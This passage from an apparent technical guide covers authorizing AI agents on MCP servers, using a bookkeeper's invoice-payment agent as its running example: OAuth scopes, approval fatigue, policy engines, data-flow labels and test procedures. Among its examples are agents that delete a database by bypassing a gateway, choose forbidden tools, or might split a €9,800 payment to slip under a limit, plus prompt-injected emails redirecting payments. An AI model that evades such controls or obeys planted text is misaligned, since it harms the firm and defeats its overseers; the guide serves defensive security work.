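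The host must also support step-up. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user's report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a version that offered no way to approve another scope during a session. The user had to log out completely and start again. This is a single report from February, and Cursor may have fixed the problem since. But users of any host that works this way have a good reason to grant every scope at the first login.

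The approval page in step 3 is a useful warning if the agent is supposed to be summarising mail and requests payment rights. It is much less useful when the bookkeeper has asked for a payment, because it shows the scope but not the amount or the account number. The page looks the same whether the model is about to pay the supplier €1,240 or an attacker €9,800. Where an identity provider grants access centrally, the bookkeeper may not see a page at all.

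### How many scopes to name in a refusal

MCP's security guidance gives servers three options for which scopes to name in a 403 reply. The minimum approach is to name only the scopes for the refused operation. The recommended approach is to add related scopes that users commonly need together. The extended approach is to also add scopes the client may need soon.

To compare them, suppose the agent starts with `invoices:read` and pays invoice 2291. On some days the bookkeeper then asks it to correct the due date on another invoice, and that change needs `invoices:write`.

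| Approach | Scopes named when the agent first tries to pay | Approval pages, payment only | Approval pages, payment and correction | Unused scopes, payment only | Unused scopes, payment and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | `payments:create` | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommended | `payments:create`, `invoices:write` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Extended | `payments:create`, `invoices:write`, `suppliers:write` | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

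If the agent only pays the invoice, the broader approaches add permissions without saving any approval pages. If the correction follows, the recommended approach saves one page. The extended approach saves no more pages unless the agent also has to add a supplier.

The recommended approach is reasonable for read-only scopes. It is a bad idea for this pair, because an agent with both `invoices:write` and `payments:create` can copy an attacker's account number into a supplier's record and then pay it. Keeping the two scopes separate is worth one extra approval page. The extended approach also comes close to bundling unrelated permissions to avoid later prompts, which the same guidance lists as a mistake.

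### Clients that request every scope

If the server's first 401 reply doesn't specify any scopes, a Model Context Protocol client is supposed to request every scope in `scopes_supported`, a list in the server's metadata. Suppose the accounting server's 401 has no `scope` value and its `scopes_supported` list contains all four accounting scopes. Desk Agent will then request permission to make payments and add suppliers even if it only needs to look up an invoice.

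Under the specification, `scopes_supported` is meant to contain only the scopes for basic functions. But the name suggests a complete list, and the guidance includes a warning against publishing every scope there. The safety of the fallback depends on developers keeping the list to those basic scopes.

Model Context Protocol justifies the fallback on the grounds that a general-purpose client has no way to determine which scopes matter on an unfamiliar server, so it requests them all and leaves the choice to the authorization server and the user. The point about unfamiliar servers is right, since Desk Agent's developers know nothing about accounting scopes. But leaving the choice to the user assumes that the approval page lets the bookkeeper refuse some of the scopes, and that the bookkeeper reads it. The guidance acknowledges that a long list may instead make users decline the whole request.

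The server's developer can avoid the problem by naming `invoices:read` in the 401 reply and listing only that scope in the metadata. If the developer won't do this, the firm's best protection is the authorization server, which may grant fewer scopes than the client requested.

### Tokens that keep growing

The rule that clients add each new scope to the old ones prevents repeated approval requests. Soormally tested step-up with MCP's official TypeScript software. The client had a reading scope and tried to change a record, so the server required the writing scope. The client requested that scope alone and lost the one for reading. Its next read failed, so it requested the reading scope alone and lost the one for writing. This cycle repeated, and the browser kept opening for approval.

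At the time, MCP's rules called for the server to repeat the client's earlier scopes in each 403 response. Soormally argued that the server should name only the scopes the operation needs and that the client should keep track of its earlier ones. The current specification divides the work this way. The Agentic AI Foundation says an agent's task may run for a long time and need more permissions as new information arrives.

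The cost is that the set of scopes never shrinks. If *S* is the set that the client has requested so far and *C* is the set in the new refusal, the next request is for *S* ∪ *C*, which always contains everything in *S*. Suppose the bookkeeper gives the agent three tasks in a row and the server uses the minimum approach:

| Task | Scopes needed | Scopes in the token | Not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
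| Pay invoice 2291 | `invoices:read`, `payments:create` | `invoices:read`, `payments:create` | 0 |
| Correct a due date | `invoices:read`, `invoices:write` | `invoices:read`, `invoices:write`, `payments:create` | 1 |
| List overdue invoices | `invoices:read` | `invoices:read`, `invoices:write`, `payments:create` | 2 |

An agent that began with the third task would have a read-only token for the accounts, so its own calls could not lose any of the €80,000. If it has already done the first two tasks, it can lose the full amount during the third.

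The specification is also inconsistent about whether clients should remember the scopes they were granted or the scopes they requested. If Desk Agent remembers the requested scopes and the bookkeeper refuses `payments:create`, Desk Agent may request it again at the next step-up. Clients should therefore remember refusals, as the guidance recommends.

The step-up procedure has no matching step for giving scopes back. An expiring access token doesn't help if the client has a refresh token, because the replacement normally has the same scopes. A firm can narrow the token again in several ways:

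- **A new login for each task.** Desk Agent discards its tokens when a task ends and starts the next one with `invoices:read`. The bookkeeper sees more approval pages.
- **A narrower renewal.** OAuth lets a client request fewer scopes when it uses a refresh token. The refresh token itself keeps its full permissions, so Desk Agent's ordinary code, not the model, must decide when to use them.
- **A short life for dangerous scopes.** The authorization server issues tokens with `payments:create` for five minutes and without a refresh token. Desk Agent keeps a separate read-only token for everything else.

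The third option suits payments best because it doesn't rely on the client to give anything up, but the agent can still make many payments in five minutes.

### Why "always allow" ignores the arguments

A scope that allows payments allows both good and bad ones, so many hosts also ask the user for approval before a tool call. Unlike the OAuth approval page, this prompt can show the amount and the account number. The user can usually choose to allow the call once or always.

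If the bookkeeper chooses "always", the host typically stores only the name of the server or tool, not the amount or recipient. Suppose the bookkeeper makes this choice when the agent pays the supplier €1,240. When the model later requests a payment of €9,800 to a new account, the host finds `create_payment` in its stored permissions and sends the call without asking the bookkeeper.

Some hosts let the user limit such a permission to one project folder. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, point out that this limits when the permission applies, not what the tool can reach. If the user allows a file search tool for a sales project, it can still search the whole home folder while the agent is working in that project.

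### How carefully people read approval prompts

People choose "always" partly because the prompts are frequent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", which resembles the consent fatigue described earlier.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of whether people refuse dangerous permission requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

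Anthropic had an interest in this result because it used it to justify auto mode, in which a model reviews each call instead of the user. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a bookkeeper with a real bank account. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent may also partly reflect differences between people with long and short sessions. Even with generous allowances for these problems, a safeguard that misses six out of seven dangerous commands isn't reliable.

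Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code. This is weaker evidence of fatigue, because most of those commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is more telling. Some of them may just want a different plan, but they seem to review plans more critically than single commands.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

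Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners' scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. The researchers conclude that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. For example, a bookkeeper who approves twenty payments on a busy day may still want to check the next one.

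### How ConLeash sets boundaries

ConLeash, a program that Li and colleagues built, replaces "always allow this tool" with "always allow calls within this boundary". It sits between the host and the server and describes each call in four parts:

- **Input location:** where the data comes from, such as one file, its folder or the whole disk.
- **Output location:** where the data goes, such as the model's context, the internal network or the internet.
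- **Sensitivity:** whether the data is sensitive.
- **Effects:** whether the call reads, writes, deletes or runs something.

Each part has an order from narrow to wide. One file is narrower than its folder, for instance, and reading is narrower than reading and writing. Writing ⊑ for "no wider than", ConLeash permits a new call under an earlier approval if

input ⊑ approved input, output ⊑ approved output, sensitivity ⊑ approved sensitivity, and effects ⊑ approved effects

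All four conditions must hold. Suppose the bookkeeper lets the agent read ordinary files in a folder of saved invoices:

| Next call | Part outside the boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read another invoice in the folder | None | Runs without a prompt |
| Read a file elsewhere on the disk | Input location | Prompt |
| Read a sensitive file in the folder | Sensitivity | Prompt |
| Delete an invoice in the folder | Effects | Prompt |

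ConLeash's prompt offers several boundaries, such as this file, this folder or everything below the parent folder. It stores the user's choice as a rule for later calls. If several rules cover a call, ConLeash applies the narrowest ones, and if those disagree, it prompts the user.

Users can also write a ban in plain language, such as "never send files outside the invoice folder to external recipients", and no later approval can override it. ConLeash tracks sensitive data through intermediate steps, so compressing a salary list before mailing it doesn't remove the sensitive label.

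A language model translates each call into the four parts, and ordinary software then applies the rules. The rule check takes 8.2 milliseconds, which the paper's summary gives as the overhead. But the translation takes 4.69 seconds per call, so the four calls for invoice 2291 would take almost 19 seconds longer. Li and colleagues expect preparing and caching the translations would remove most of this delay.

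### Results on 984 traces

The researchers tested ConLeash on ConsentBench, a benchmark they built from 13 MCP servers. It contains 984 traces (sequences of tool calls) with 3,538 steps in total. At each step, ConLeash had to allow the call, block it or ask.

| Type of trace | Traces | Steps correct, one server | Steps correct, several servers | Whole traces correct, one server | Whole traces correct, several servers |
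|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays within the boundary | 203 | 100.0% | 97.8% | 100.0% | 85.0% |
| Crosses a boundary | 640 | 99.0% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 84.0% |
| Breaks a user's ban | 141 | 93.6% | 95.4% | 86.4% | 73.9% |
| All | 984 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 96.1% | 82.6% |

Overall, ConLeash decided 98.2 per cent of steps correctly and flagged every call that crossed a boundary. The bookkeeper's task involves both mail and accounts, so the multi-server results are the relevant ones. In those tests, ConLeash made at least one mistake in about one trace in six. Some mistakes were only unnecessary prompts, but it also missed some violations of users' bans. For example, it couldn't enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events", because its rule language can't express the difference between internal and external mail domains.

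These scores are weak evidence of whether the boundaries match what users want. A language model generated the traces, and the researchers derived the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether the model translates calls consistently. It also contains only two financial traces, neither of which crosses a boundary. The four parts don't include an amount of money, so a €9,800 payment could fall within the same boundary as one of €1,240.

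The test on real work is more informative. Li and colleagues replayed 50 sessions from six developers at two companies, with 1,435 tool calls. They counted 291 boundary crossings, of which ConLeash detected 278. "Always allow" detected none, by design. Claude Code's auto mode caught six. That is compatible with its 89 per cent in Anthropic's test, because it checks for dangerous actions rather than departures from earlier approvals. A crossing isn't necessarily harmful, and the user might have approved many of the 291.

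### The 16-person study

Sixteen people then tried ConLeash and an ordinary prompt with "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". Each person completed three tasks with each version, and the researchers varied the order. Participants chose a standing permission in 46.3 per cent of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3 per cent with the ordinary prompt. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

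In three further tasks, the participants wrote bans and then worked with a live agent. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 bans. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague.

These standing permissions had boundaries, and a call outside them caused a new prompt, so the increase in their number is less worrying than it would normally be. The study therefore shows that people will use narrower permissions when the prompt offers them. It doesn't establish that narrower permissions are safer, because Li and colleagues report which options the participants chose, but not how often they refused the harmful calls.

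The sample is also small, with 16 participants recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. Even if it were random, the true share who prefer ConLeash could be as low as about 70 per cent. One of the researchers moderated each session, which may have made participants more careful or more polite about the new tool. Each session lasted about an hour, so the study can't show whether people would still read ConLeash's options after a month.

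Yan gives some reason to doubt that standing rules catch more unrequested actions than reviewing each action does. In that study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. Another began by setting standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The second group blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 per cent in the first.

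The standing rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. Yan recruited part of this group later, so the comparison isn't fully random. Some of the actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, may also have seemed helpful. ConLeash asks about a concrete call instead of a general category, which may lead to better choices, but it also depends on how the user responds to the next prompt.

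For the invoice task, the firm can let the reading tools run without prompts and require approval only for `create_payment`, without an "always" option. The bookkeeper then sees one prompt instead of four, and it should show the amount, the supplier and whether the account number has changed. This is manageable for three invoices a month, but few people would read every prompt for three thousand, so at that volume the firm needs limits that don't depend on a person checking each payment.

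### Test: attempt a write with a read-only token

The tester gets a token with only the `invoices:read` scope and uses it to call `read_invoice` on a test invoice, which should work. The tester then uses the same token to call `update_invoice`, for example to change the due date. This second call should go directly to the accounting server, because Desk Agent might start step-up automatically and hide the server's first reply.

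The server must reply with a 403 that contains `error="insufficient_scope"` and `scope="invoices:write"`. The tester then reads the invoice again to confirm that the date hasn't changed. Other replies indicate different faults:

- **The date changes.** The server doesn't enforce its scopes, and the firm should disconnect it.
- **A 403 names further scopes, such as `payments:create`.** The server blocks the write but would lead clients to request too much. MCP's guidance permits related scopes here, but the firm should ask the vendor to remove any that allow irreversible actions.
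- **A normal reply contains an error message from the tool.** The invoice is safe, but Desk Agent can't tell which scope to request.

The tester repeats the `update_invoice` call through Desk Agent and refuses the request on the approval page. Desk Agent should report the refusal and not keep reopening the browser. The tester then tries again and approves the request. The new token should contain `invoices:read` and `invoices:write` but not `payments:create`.

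## Enforcing limits on individual tool calls

A token with the `payments:create` scope lets the agent pay any amount to any account. The easiest way to restrict the agent further is to write limits into the model's instructions. In May 2026, Uppala tested how well models follow instructions about which tools they may use (*Prompts Don't Protect*, 2026).

### Telling a model which tools it may use

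Uppala assembled 507 tools based on real services, such as Stripe and GitHub, and labelled each by subject, such as payments or analytics. Each agent was allowed to use only one subject's tools. In each of the 200 hand-written tasks, the tool that best matched the request belonged to a subject the agent wasn't allowed to use. Fifty tasks named the forbidden operation, fifty only implied it, fifty claimed special authority, and fifty started with a harmless request and led up to a forbidden one. In one task, someone claiming to be the CFO told an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue an urgent $5,000 refund. The model had between 71 and 182 tools to choose from, including the forbidden ones.

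| Model | Forbidden tool chosen, no guidance | With a list of allowed tools | Behind a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Nobody had told the models which tools were forbidden in the "no guidance" tests, so those rates don't show disobedience, but models given the list did break an explicit rule. The list helped some models much more than others, and it raised Qwen's rate from 52 to 58 per cent for requests that only implied the forbidden action.

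These rates probably overstate the problem, because Uppala forced the models to choose a tool. In a separate experiment, Uppala let them decline and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With only the list to guide it, Haiku made no call for 99 of them, which suggests that much of its 11.5 per cent came from the forced choice. Llama did the same for only 13. Dong and colleagues found a similar difference between models.

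Uppala's proxy sits between the agent and the servers and checks each agent's role twice. When the client requests the tool list, the proxy returns only the tools the role permits. When the model calls a tool, the proxy checks the role again, in case the model names a tool that wasn't on the list. No forbidden call got through, which follows from the design, as in Hagverdiyev's paired replay. The proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to return a tool list, and it refused no permitted call.

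Hiding tools isn't enough for the bookkeeper's agent, which needs `create_payment` but with limits on its arguments.

### How a policy engine decides

A policy engine can apply such limits outside the model. The software that carries the tool call, called the enforcement point, holds the call and sends the engine a description of it:

| Input | Value for invoice 2291 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
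| User | The bookkeeper | The verified token |
| Agent | Desk Agent | The verified token |
| Tool | `create_payment` | The tool call |
| Arguments | €1,240 and an account number | The tool call |
| Context | 10:30, and the list of approved accounts | The firm's clock and records |

The model controls only which tool is called and with what arguments. If the enforcement point also relied on the model for the user's identity or the current time, a misled agent could supply whatever values the rule accepts.

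The engine refuses any call that no rule allows, so a tool that the vendor adds later is blocked until someone writes a rule that allows it. A rule that forbids a call normally overrides any rule that allows it. Some systems can also hold a call until a person approves it.

Designers disagree about how much to tell the agent after a refusal. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tells the agent the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments, which helps an honest agent finish its task. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives only a general failure, without the rule or the reason. The general failure seems safer for payments, because an agent that learns of a €5,000 limit may split a €9,800 payment into two of €4,900.

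### A rule for paying invoices

In plain words, the firm's rule could be: "Desk Agent may pay up to €5,000 from the supplier account, to an approved account number, between 9:00 and 17:00, when it acts for someone in the invoice payments group." In Cedar, a language for authorization rules, this becomes:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"desk-agent",
  action == Action::"create_payment",
  resource == BankAccount::"suppliers"
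)
when {
  context.user in Group::"invoice-payers" &&
  context.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.amount_cents <= 500000 &&
  resource.approved_accounts.contains(context.to_account) &&
  context.hour >= 9 &&
  context.hour < 17
};
```

All the conditions must hold. The amount is in cents because Cedar's ordinary numbers are whole numbers. Cedar doesn't look up the current time, so the enforcement point has to supply the hour.

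| Requested payment | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| €1,240 to the supplier at 10:30 | Allow | All conditions hold |
| €9,800 to a new account at 10:30 | Refuse | Amount and account |
| €1,240 to a new account at 10:30 | Refuse | Account |
| €1,240 to the supplier at 02:00 | Refuse | Time |
| €4,900 to the supplier, twice | Allow both | The rule checks each payment separately |

To limit the daily total to €10,000, the enforcement point can supply the amount already paid that day, and the rule can add the condition `context.paid_today_cents + context.amount_cents <= 1000000`. If two payments arrive together, however, the engine may check both against the same total and allow both, even if together they exceed the limit. The enforcement point therefore has to finish recording one payment before it checks the next.

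### Where to enforce the rule

The firm can enforce the rule in the host, a gateway, the accounting server or the bank. A gateway, such as Uppala's proxy, is a program through which all agents reach their MCP servers.

| Place | What it can see | Who could bypass it | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The user's instruction and all the agent's calls and results, including built-in tools | Any other program with a copy of the token | One agent stops or loses its limits |
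| Gateway | Calls and results for every server behind it | The host's built-in tools, and any program that can reach a server directly | All agents stop or lose their limits |
| MCP server | Its own calls and the verified user | Anyone with a separate credential for the bank | This server's tools stop or lose their limits |
| Downstream service | Every request on the account, but not the conversation behind it | Someone who can change the bank's own settings | Payments stop for staff too, or lose their limits |

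The developer decides whether agents stop or lose their limits when a call can't be checked against them. The design by Millstone and colleagues refuses the call if it can't establish the agent's identity, load the rules or evaluate them. This is the right choice for payments, although an outage then stops every payment.

Shi and colleagues' software can run in two of these places. As a library inside the agent, it can check built-in tools, but a developer has to change the agent's code. As a proxy, it works with an unmodified agent but can't check tool calls that don't go through it. The PocketOS agent deleted the database by sending a web request directly, which would not have passed through a gateway for MCP calls.

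Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through* reports a broader objection to gateways from Michael Schwartz, head of the identity software company Gluu. He argues that enforcing security at the gateway implies that all traffic behind it is trusted. Zero trust, the practice of checking every request wherever it comes from, is supposed to avoid that assumption. Schwartz wants every service to have its own policy engine and decision log.

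The objection is sound for the bookkeeper's firm. If the accounting server relies on the gateway to check amounts, an intruder elsewhere on the company network who has a valid token can make payments of any size. The server could accept connections only from the gateway, but an intruder in the gateway would still have full access.

Under Schwartz's alternative, a firm with twelve servers would have to keep twelve sets of rules up to date, and an outside vendor may not let the firm install its engine. A service also can't detect that an account number in a payment came from an email on another server. The firm should therefore enforce payment limits as close to the payment as possible, at the bank or in the accounting server, and use the host or gateway for rules that involve several servers.

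### Progent's privilege rules

Progent, the software by Shi and colleagues, checks each tool call against rules on the tool's name and arguments. In its notation, limits on the amount and the recipient would look like this:

```text
forbid create_payment when { not (amount_eur <= 5000) },
  fallback return "Payment not allowed"
allow create_payment when { to_account in [approved accounts] },
  fallback return "Payment not allowed"
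```

Progent checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks the call if none applies. A blocked call triggers a fallback, which can return a message, ask the user or stop the agent. The rules' conditions refer only to the call's arguments, so the firm would have to enforce the time limit elsewhere.

A company can write fixed rules that apply to every task. Progent applies these before any rules a language model has generated for the task. If a company rule allows a call, the task's rules can't block it. A company rule that allows payments of up to €5,000 would therefore override a task rule that allows only one payment of €1,240. Company rules are safer if they forbid what must never happen and leave the rest to the task's rules.

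Progent also checks changes to the task's rules. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that a set of rules *P* allows. A change from *P* to *P′* takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A change to the rules needs no approval if the new rules allow nothing the old ones didn't. A solver checks this by trying to prove it for all possible arguments. Lowering the payment limit from €5,000 to €2,000 passes. Adding a 41st supplier requires approval, even if the same change also lowers the limit, because it permits some new payments. In the researchers' tests, only 6 per cent of changes needed approval.

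Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, now an old model, on two benchmarks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, and the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The model wrote the task rules and every change was approved automatically, so these results don't depend on a careful user. Claude Sonnet 4 already resisted most attacks, and Progent reduced the success rate from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent. The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, because Progent can't stop misuse of a permitted action.

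*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete rules. It also warns that planted text in a tool result may cause an automatic update to loosen those rules. The solver check prevents this only if whoever approves changes rejects the bad ones.

Progent adds little delay. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) measured its running time on AgentDojo at about 1.2 times that of an undefended agent, compared with 7.3 times for Drift, a similar defence. *ToolFence* (2026) measured 1.63 times for its own argument checks, which call a model only when the rules don't settle the matter, and 12.95 times for CaMeL, which repeatedly has a model write code for the task. Most of the delay in these slower designs comes from extra model calls.

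### Enforcement at a trusted tool boundary

Progent checks calls but not what comes back. The boundary by Millstone and colleagues, published in August 2026, checks both, so that the model never receives data it shouldn't have. Suppose the agent only has to list overdue invoices. A call to `read_invoice` would then pass through these steps:

1. The boundary takes the agent's identity from the platform, not from the call, and selects its rules.
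2. It translates the call into an action, a resource and arguments, and decides whether to allow, refuse or hold it.
3. It can narrow an allowed request, for example to unpaid invoices only.
4. The accounting server returns the records.
5. The boundary removes any records and fields that the rules exclude, such as bank details, and masks secrets in the remaining text.
6. The model receives only what is left.

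The researchers tested a simplified version on 71 tasks using imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. They gave four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) six data-handling rules in the prompt and ran each model with and without the boundary.

| Outcome | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
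| A forbidden change took effect | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| The answer contained an exact protected value | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Any of these failures | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work finished without a failure or leak | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The groups of similar tasks varied in size. With each group weighted equally, the boundary reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% interval 27.7 to 54.9).

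The prompt rules mostly changed the agents' final answers. With neither the rules nor the boundary, 27.5 per cent of answers contained an exact protected value, compared with 3.7 per cent with the rules alone. But protected data reached the model almost as often with the rules alone (52.1 per cent) as with neither (55.1 per cent).

The 18-point fall in fulfilled tasks overstates how much useful work was lost. The boundary was supposed to refuse or hold the requested operation in 12 of the 71 tasks, and all 12 were scored as unfulfilled. If the agents without the boundary completed those 12 as often as the rest, those tasks account for about 13 of the points lost, and the remaining five or so are the better estimate of lost useful work. Only five of the 71 tasks should have passed through unchanged, too few to establish how often the boundary would obstruct ordinary work.

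The researchers didn't measure the delay the boundary adds, but it is probably short because the boundary makes no extra model calls. Their employer, Redpanda Data, has a production version of the system. The tests didn't use a live service or an MCP connection.

Some information still leaked. In four answers, the agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, the agent searched by the hidden email field and reported how many records matched each search term, which revealed parts of the addresses. A firm can reduce the second kind of leak by blocking searches on fields the agent may not read.

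### Rules on where data may go

Data-flow rules attach labels to data and check those labels before each tool call. For example, they can keep a salary mentioned in one email out of a reply to a supplier.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two labels for data. One lists who may read the data, and the other states whether it comes from a trusted source. Text that draws on several sources may be read only by people allowed to read all of them, and it is untrusted if any of them is untrusted.

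Suppose the supplier's email has the readers {bookkeeper, supplier} and the salary email has {bookkeeper, payroll manager}. A message based on both has only the reader {bookkeeper}. For a message *d* to the recipients *R*, the rule is:

allow the message only if *R* ⊆ readers(*d*)

The software lets the agent send the supplier a reply based only on the supplier's email. It blocks a reply that also uses information from the salary email, even though the agent has permission to use both `read_mail` and `send_mail`.

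The software can't reliably determine which parts of its input a model used, so the simplest approach is to assume the model used all of it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) tracks data this way to catch paraphrases and coded references, which a filter that reads only the outgoing text may miss. Its labels come from the people the data concerns, or from existing contact and access lists. The firm could likewise label its bank balance for staff only, so that the supplier who asks for it "for verification" would not get it.

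The second label protects actions such as payments. Costa and colleagues allow a consequential call only if no untrusted data influenced it. In its simplest form, this rule would also stop legitimate payments, because the agent has read the supplier's email by the time it requests one. Their system, FIDES, works around this by hiding untrusted text from the main model:

1. FIDES stores the email as a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
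2. If the task needs something from the text, a separate model without tools reads it and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no.
3. The main model decides what to do, and FIDES inserts the stored text into a call only where the rules permit it.

For invoice 2291, the main model can take the amount and account number from the trusted accounting records without reading the white text. A yes-or-no answer could still be wrong, but it can't contain a new account number.

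These rules don't stop indirect leaks. If the agent proposes a meeting on Tuesday when the firm is short of money and on Thursday when it isn't, someone who knows the pattern can tell from the day whether money is short. Costa and colleagues exclude such leaks from their guarantee because preventing them would also block much harmless work.

The rules already have a cost. According to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, strict rules of this kind reduce the share of completed AgentDojo tasks by up to 30 per cent. They argue that this comparison is unfair, because agents without such rules often need a person to approve each consequential call. They therefore counted the approvals that four designs needed with OpenAI's o3-mini model:

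| Design | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels and rules | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia, a version of FIDES that plans around the rules | 59.1% | About 17 |

Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user approves the email instead of ten separate calls. But endorsing the supplier's email would also make its hidden white text trusted, so the host would have to show the bookkeeper everything the model will read.

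The study assumes that people stop every harmful call that reaches them, but Anthropic's test of permission prompts gives reason to doubt this. Fewer prompts might make people more careful, but Kolluri and colleagues didn't test this.

*APPA* (2026) tries to reduce unnecessary refusals by examining untrusted data in a temporary branch of the agent's work. Only a short, structured result returns to the main branch. Agents completed between 64.2 and 91 per cent of their tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The lower figure suggests that agents still do considerably worse on some kinds of work.

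### Who writes the rules, and what a wrong refusal costs

The person responsible for the data should set the outer limits, because an agent's developer has an interest in making it capable. In Millstone and colleagues' system, the data owner's rules set the maximum, and rules for a particular agent can only lower it. In the bookkeeper's firm, the head of finance might set the €5,000 limit, and whoever configures Desk Agent could lower it to €2,000 but not raise it.

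Someone at the firm also has to review the rules whenever a pinned tool definition changes. If the accounting vendor adds a `currency` argument, for example, a limit of 5,000 may no longer be in euros. Writing rules on returned data requires knowing which fields a tool returns, but Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools described their output in a machine-readable form.

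Cedar's analysis tools can help with part of this review by finding rules that conflict or never take effect, but they can't check whether €5,000 is the right limit or whether someone left out a supplier.

A wrong refusal takes up staff time and sometimes makes a payment late. Suppose a firm pays 3,000 invoices a month and its rules wrongly refuse 2 per cent. If each of these 60 refusals takes ten minutes to sort out, the firm loses ten hours a month. That may be a smaller loss than one fraudulent payment of €9,800. The greater danger is that staff grow tired of the refusals and ask for a limit so high that it no longer protects anything.

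Holding a doubtful payment for approval is often better than refusing it. For example, the firm could hold payments between €5,000 and €10,000 to approved suppliers and refuse any payment to an unknown account. The approval must apply only to the exact payment the person saw, and a held payment should expire if nobody answers. To avoid approval fatigue, Millstone and colleagues recommend reviewing the rules if the number of held calls rises.

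### Test: replay allowed and forbidden values

The tester connects the accounting server to the bank's test system and starts with a payment that the rule allows, €1,240 to an approved account at 10:30 on behalf of the bookkeeper. The tester then resends it with one change at a time. A script should send the calls, because the model might choose different values. The enforcement point also needs a test clock.

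| Change | Expected decision |
|---|---|
| None | Allow |
| Amount of €5,000.00 | Allow |
| Amount of €5,000.01 | Refuse |
| Amount of −€1,240 | Refuse |
| Account number not on the approved list | Refuse |
| No account number | Refuse |
| Time of 08:59 | Refuse |
| Time of 16:59 | Allow |
| Time of 17:00 | Refuse |
| User outside the invoice payments group | Refuse |

For each call, the tester compares the expected decision with the engine's log and with the bank's test records, which must show exactly three payments. If a refused payment appears in the bank's records, the engine made the right decision but the enforcement point did not enforce it.

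If the firm has a daily limit, the tester also sends two simultaneous payments that are each allowed on their own but together exceed the limit. Only one may succeed. To test a data-flow rule, the tester has the agent read an invented salary and then tries to send a reply containing it to an outside address. The enforcement point must block the reply.

The tester then stops the policy engine and repeats the permitted payment, which must now fail. If the firm uses a gateway, the tester restarts the engine and sends the €5,000.01 payment directly to the accounting server, which must refuse it too.

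Finally, the tester deletes one condition, such as the time limit, from a copy of the rule and replays all the calls. If no decision changes, the test calls don't cover that condition, and the tester needs to add a call that does.

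## Deriving permissions from the user's task

If the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay one supplier €1,240, the firm's €5,000 rule would still let it pay €4,900 to a different approved supplier. Task-scoped authorization prevents this by limiting the agent to the operations the task requires. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, a person listed the permitted operations for each task. That is impractical for 3,000 invoices a month, so researchers have built systems that derive the permissions from the user's request.

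### The case against finer scopes

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that scopes can't do this job, however finely a developer divides them. A scope permits a kind of operation, such as transferring money, while a task also fixes the values, such as $100 to Bob. They give three reasons why finer scopes can't make up the difference:

- A payment has several arguments, so the number of possible combinations grows quickly.
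- A developer has to divide amounts into ranges, and each range permits amounts that the user didn't request.
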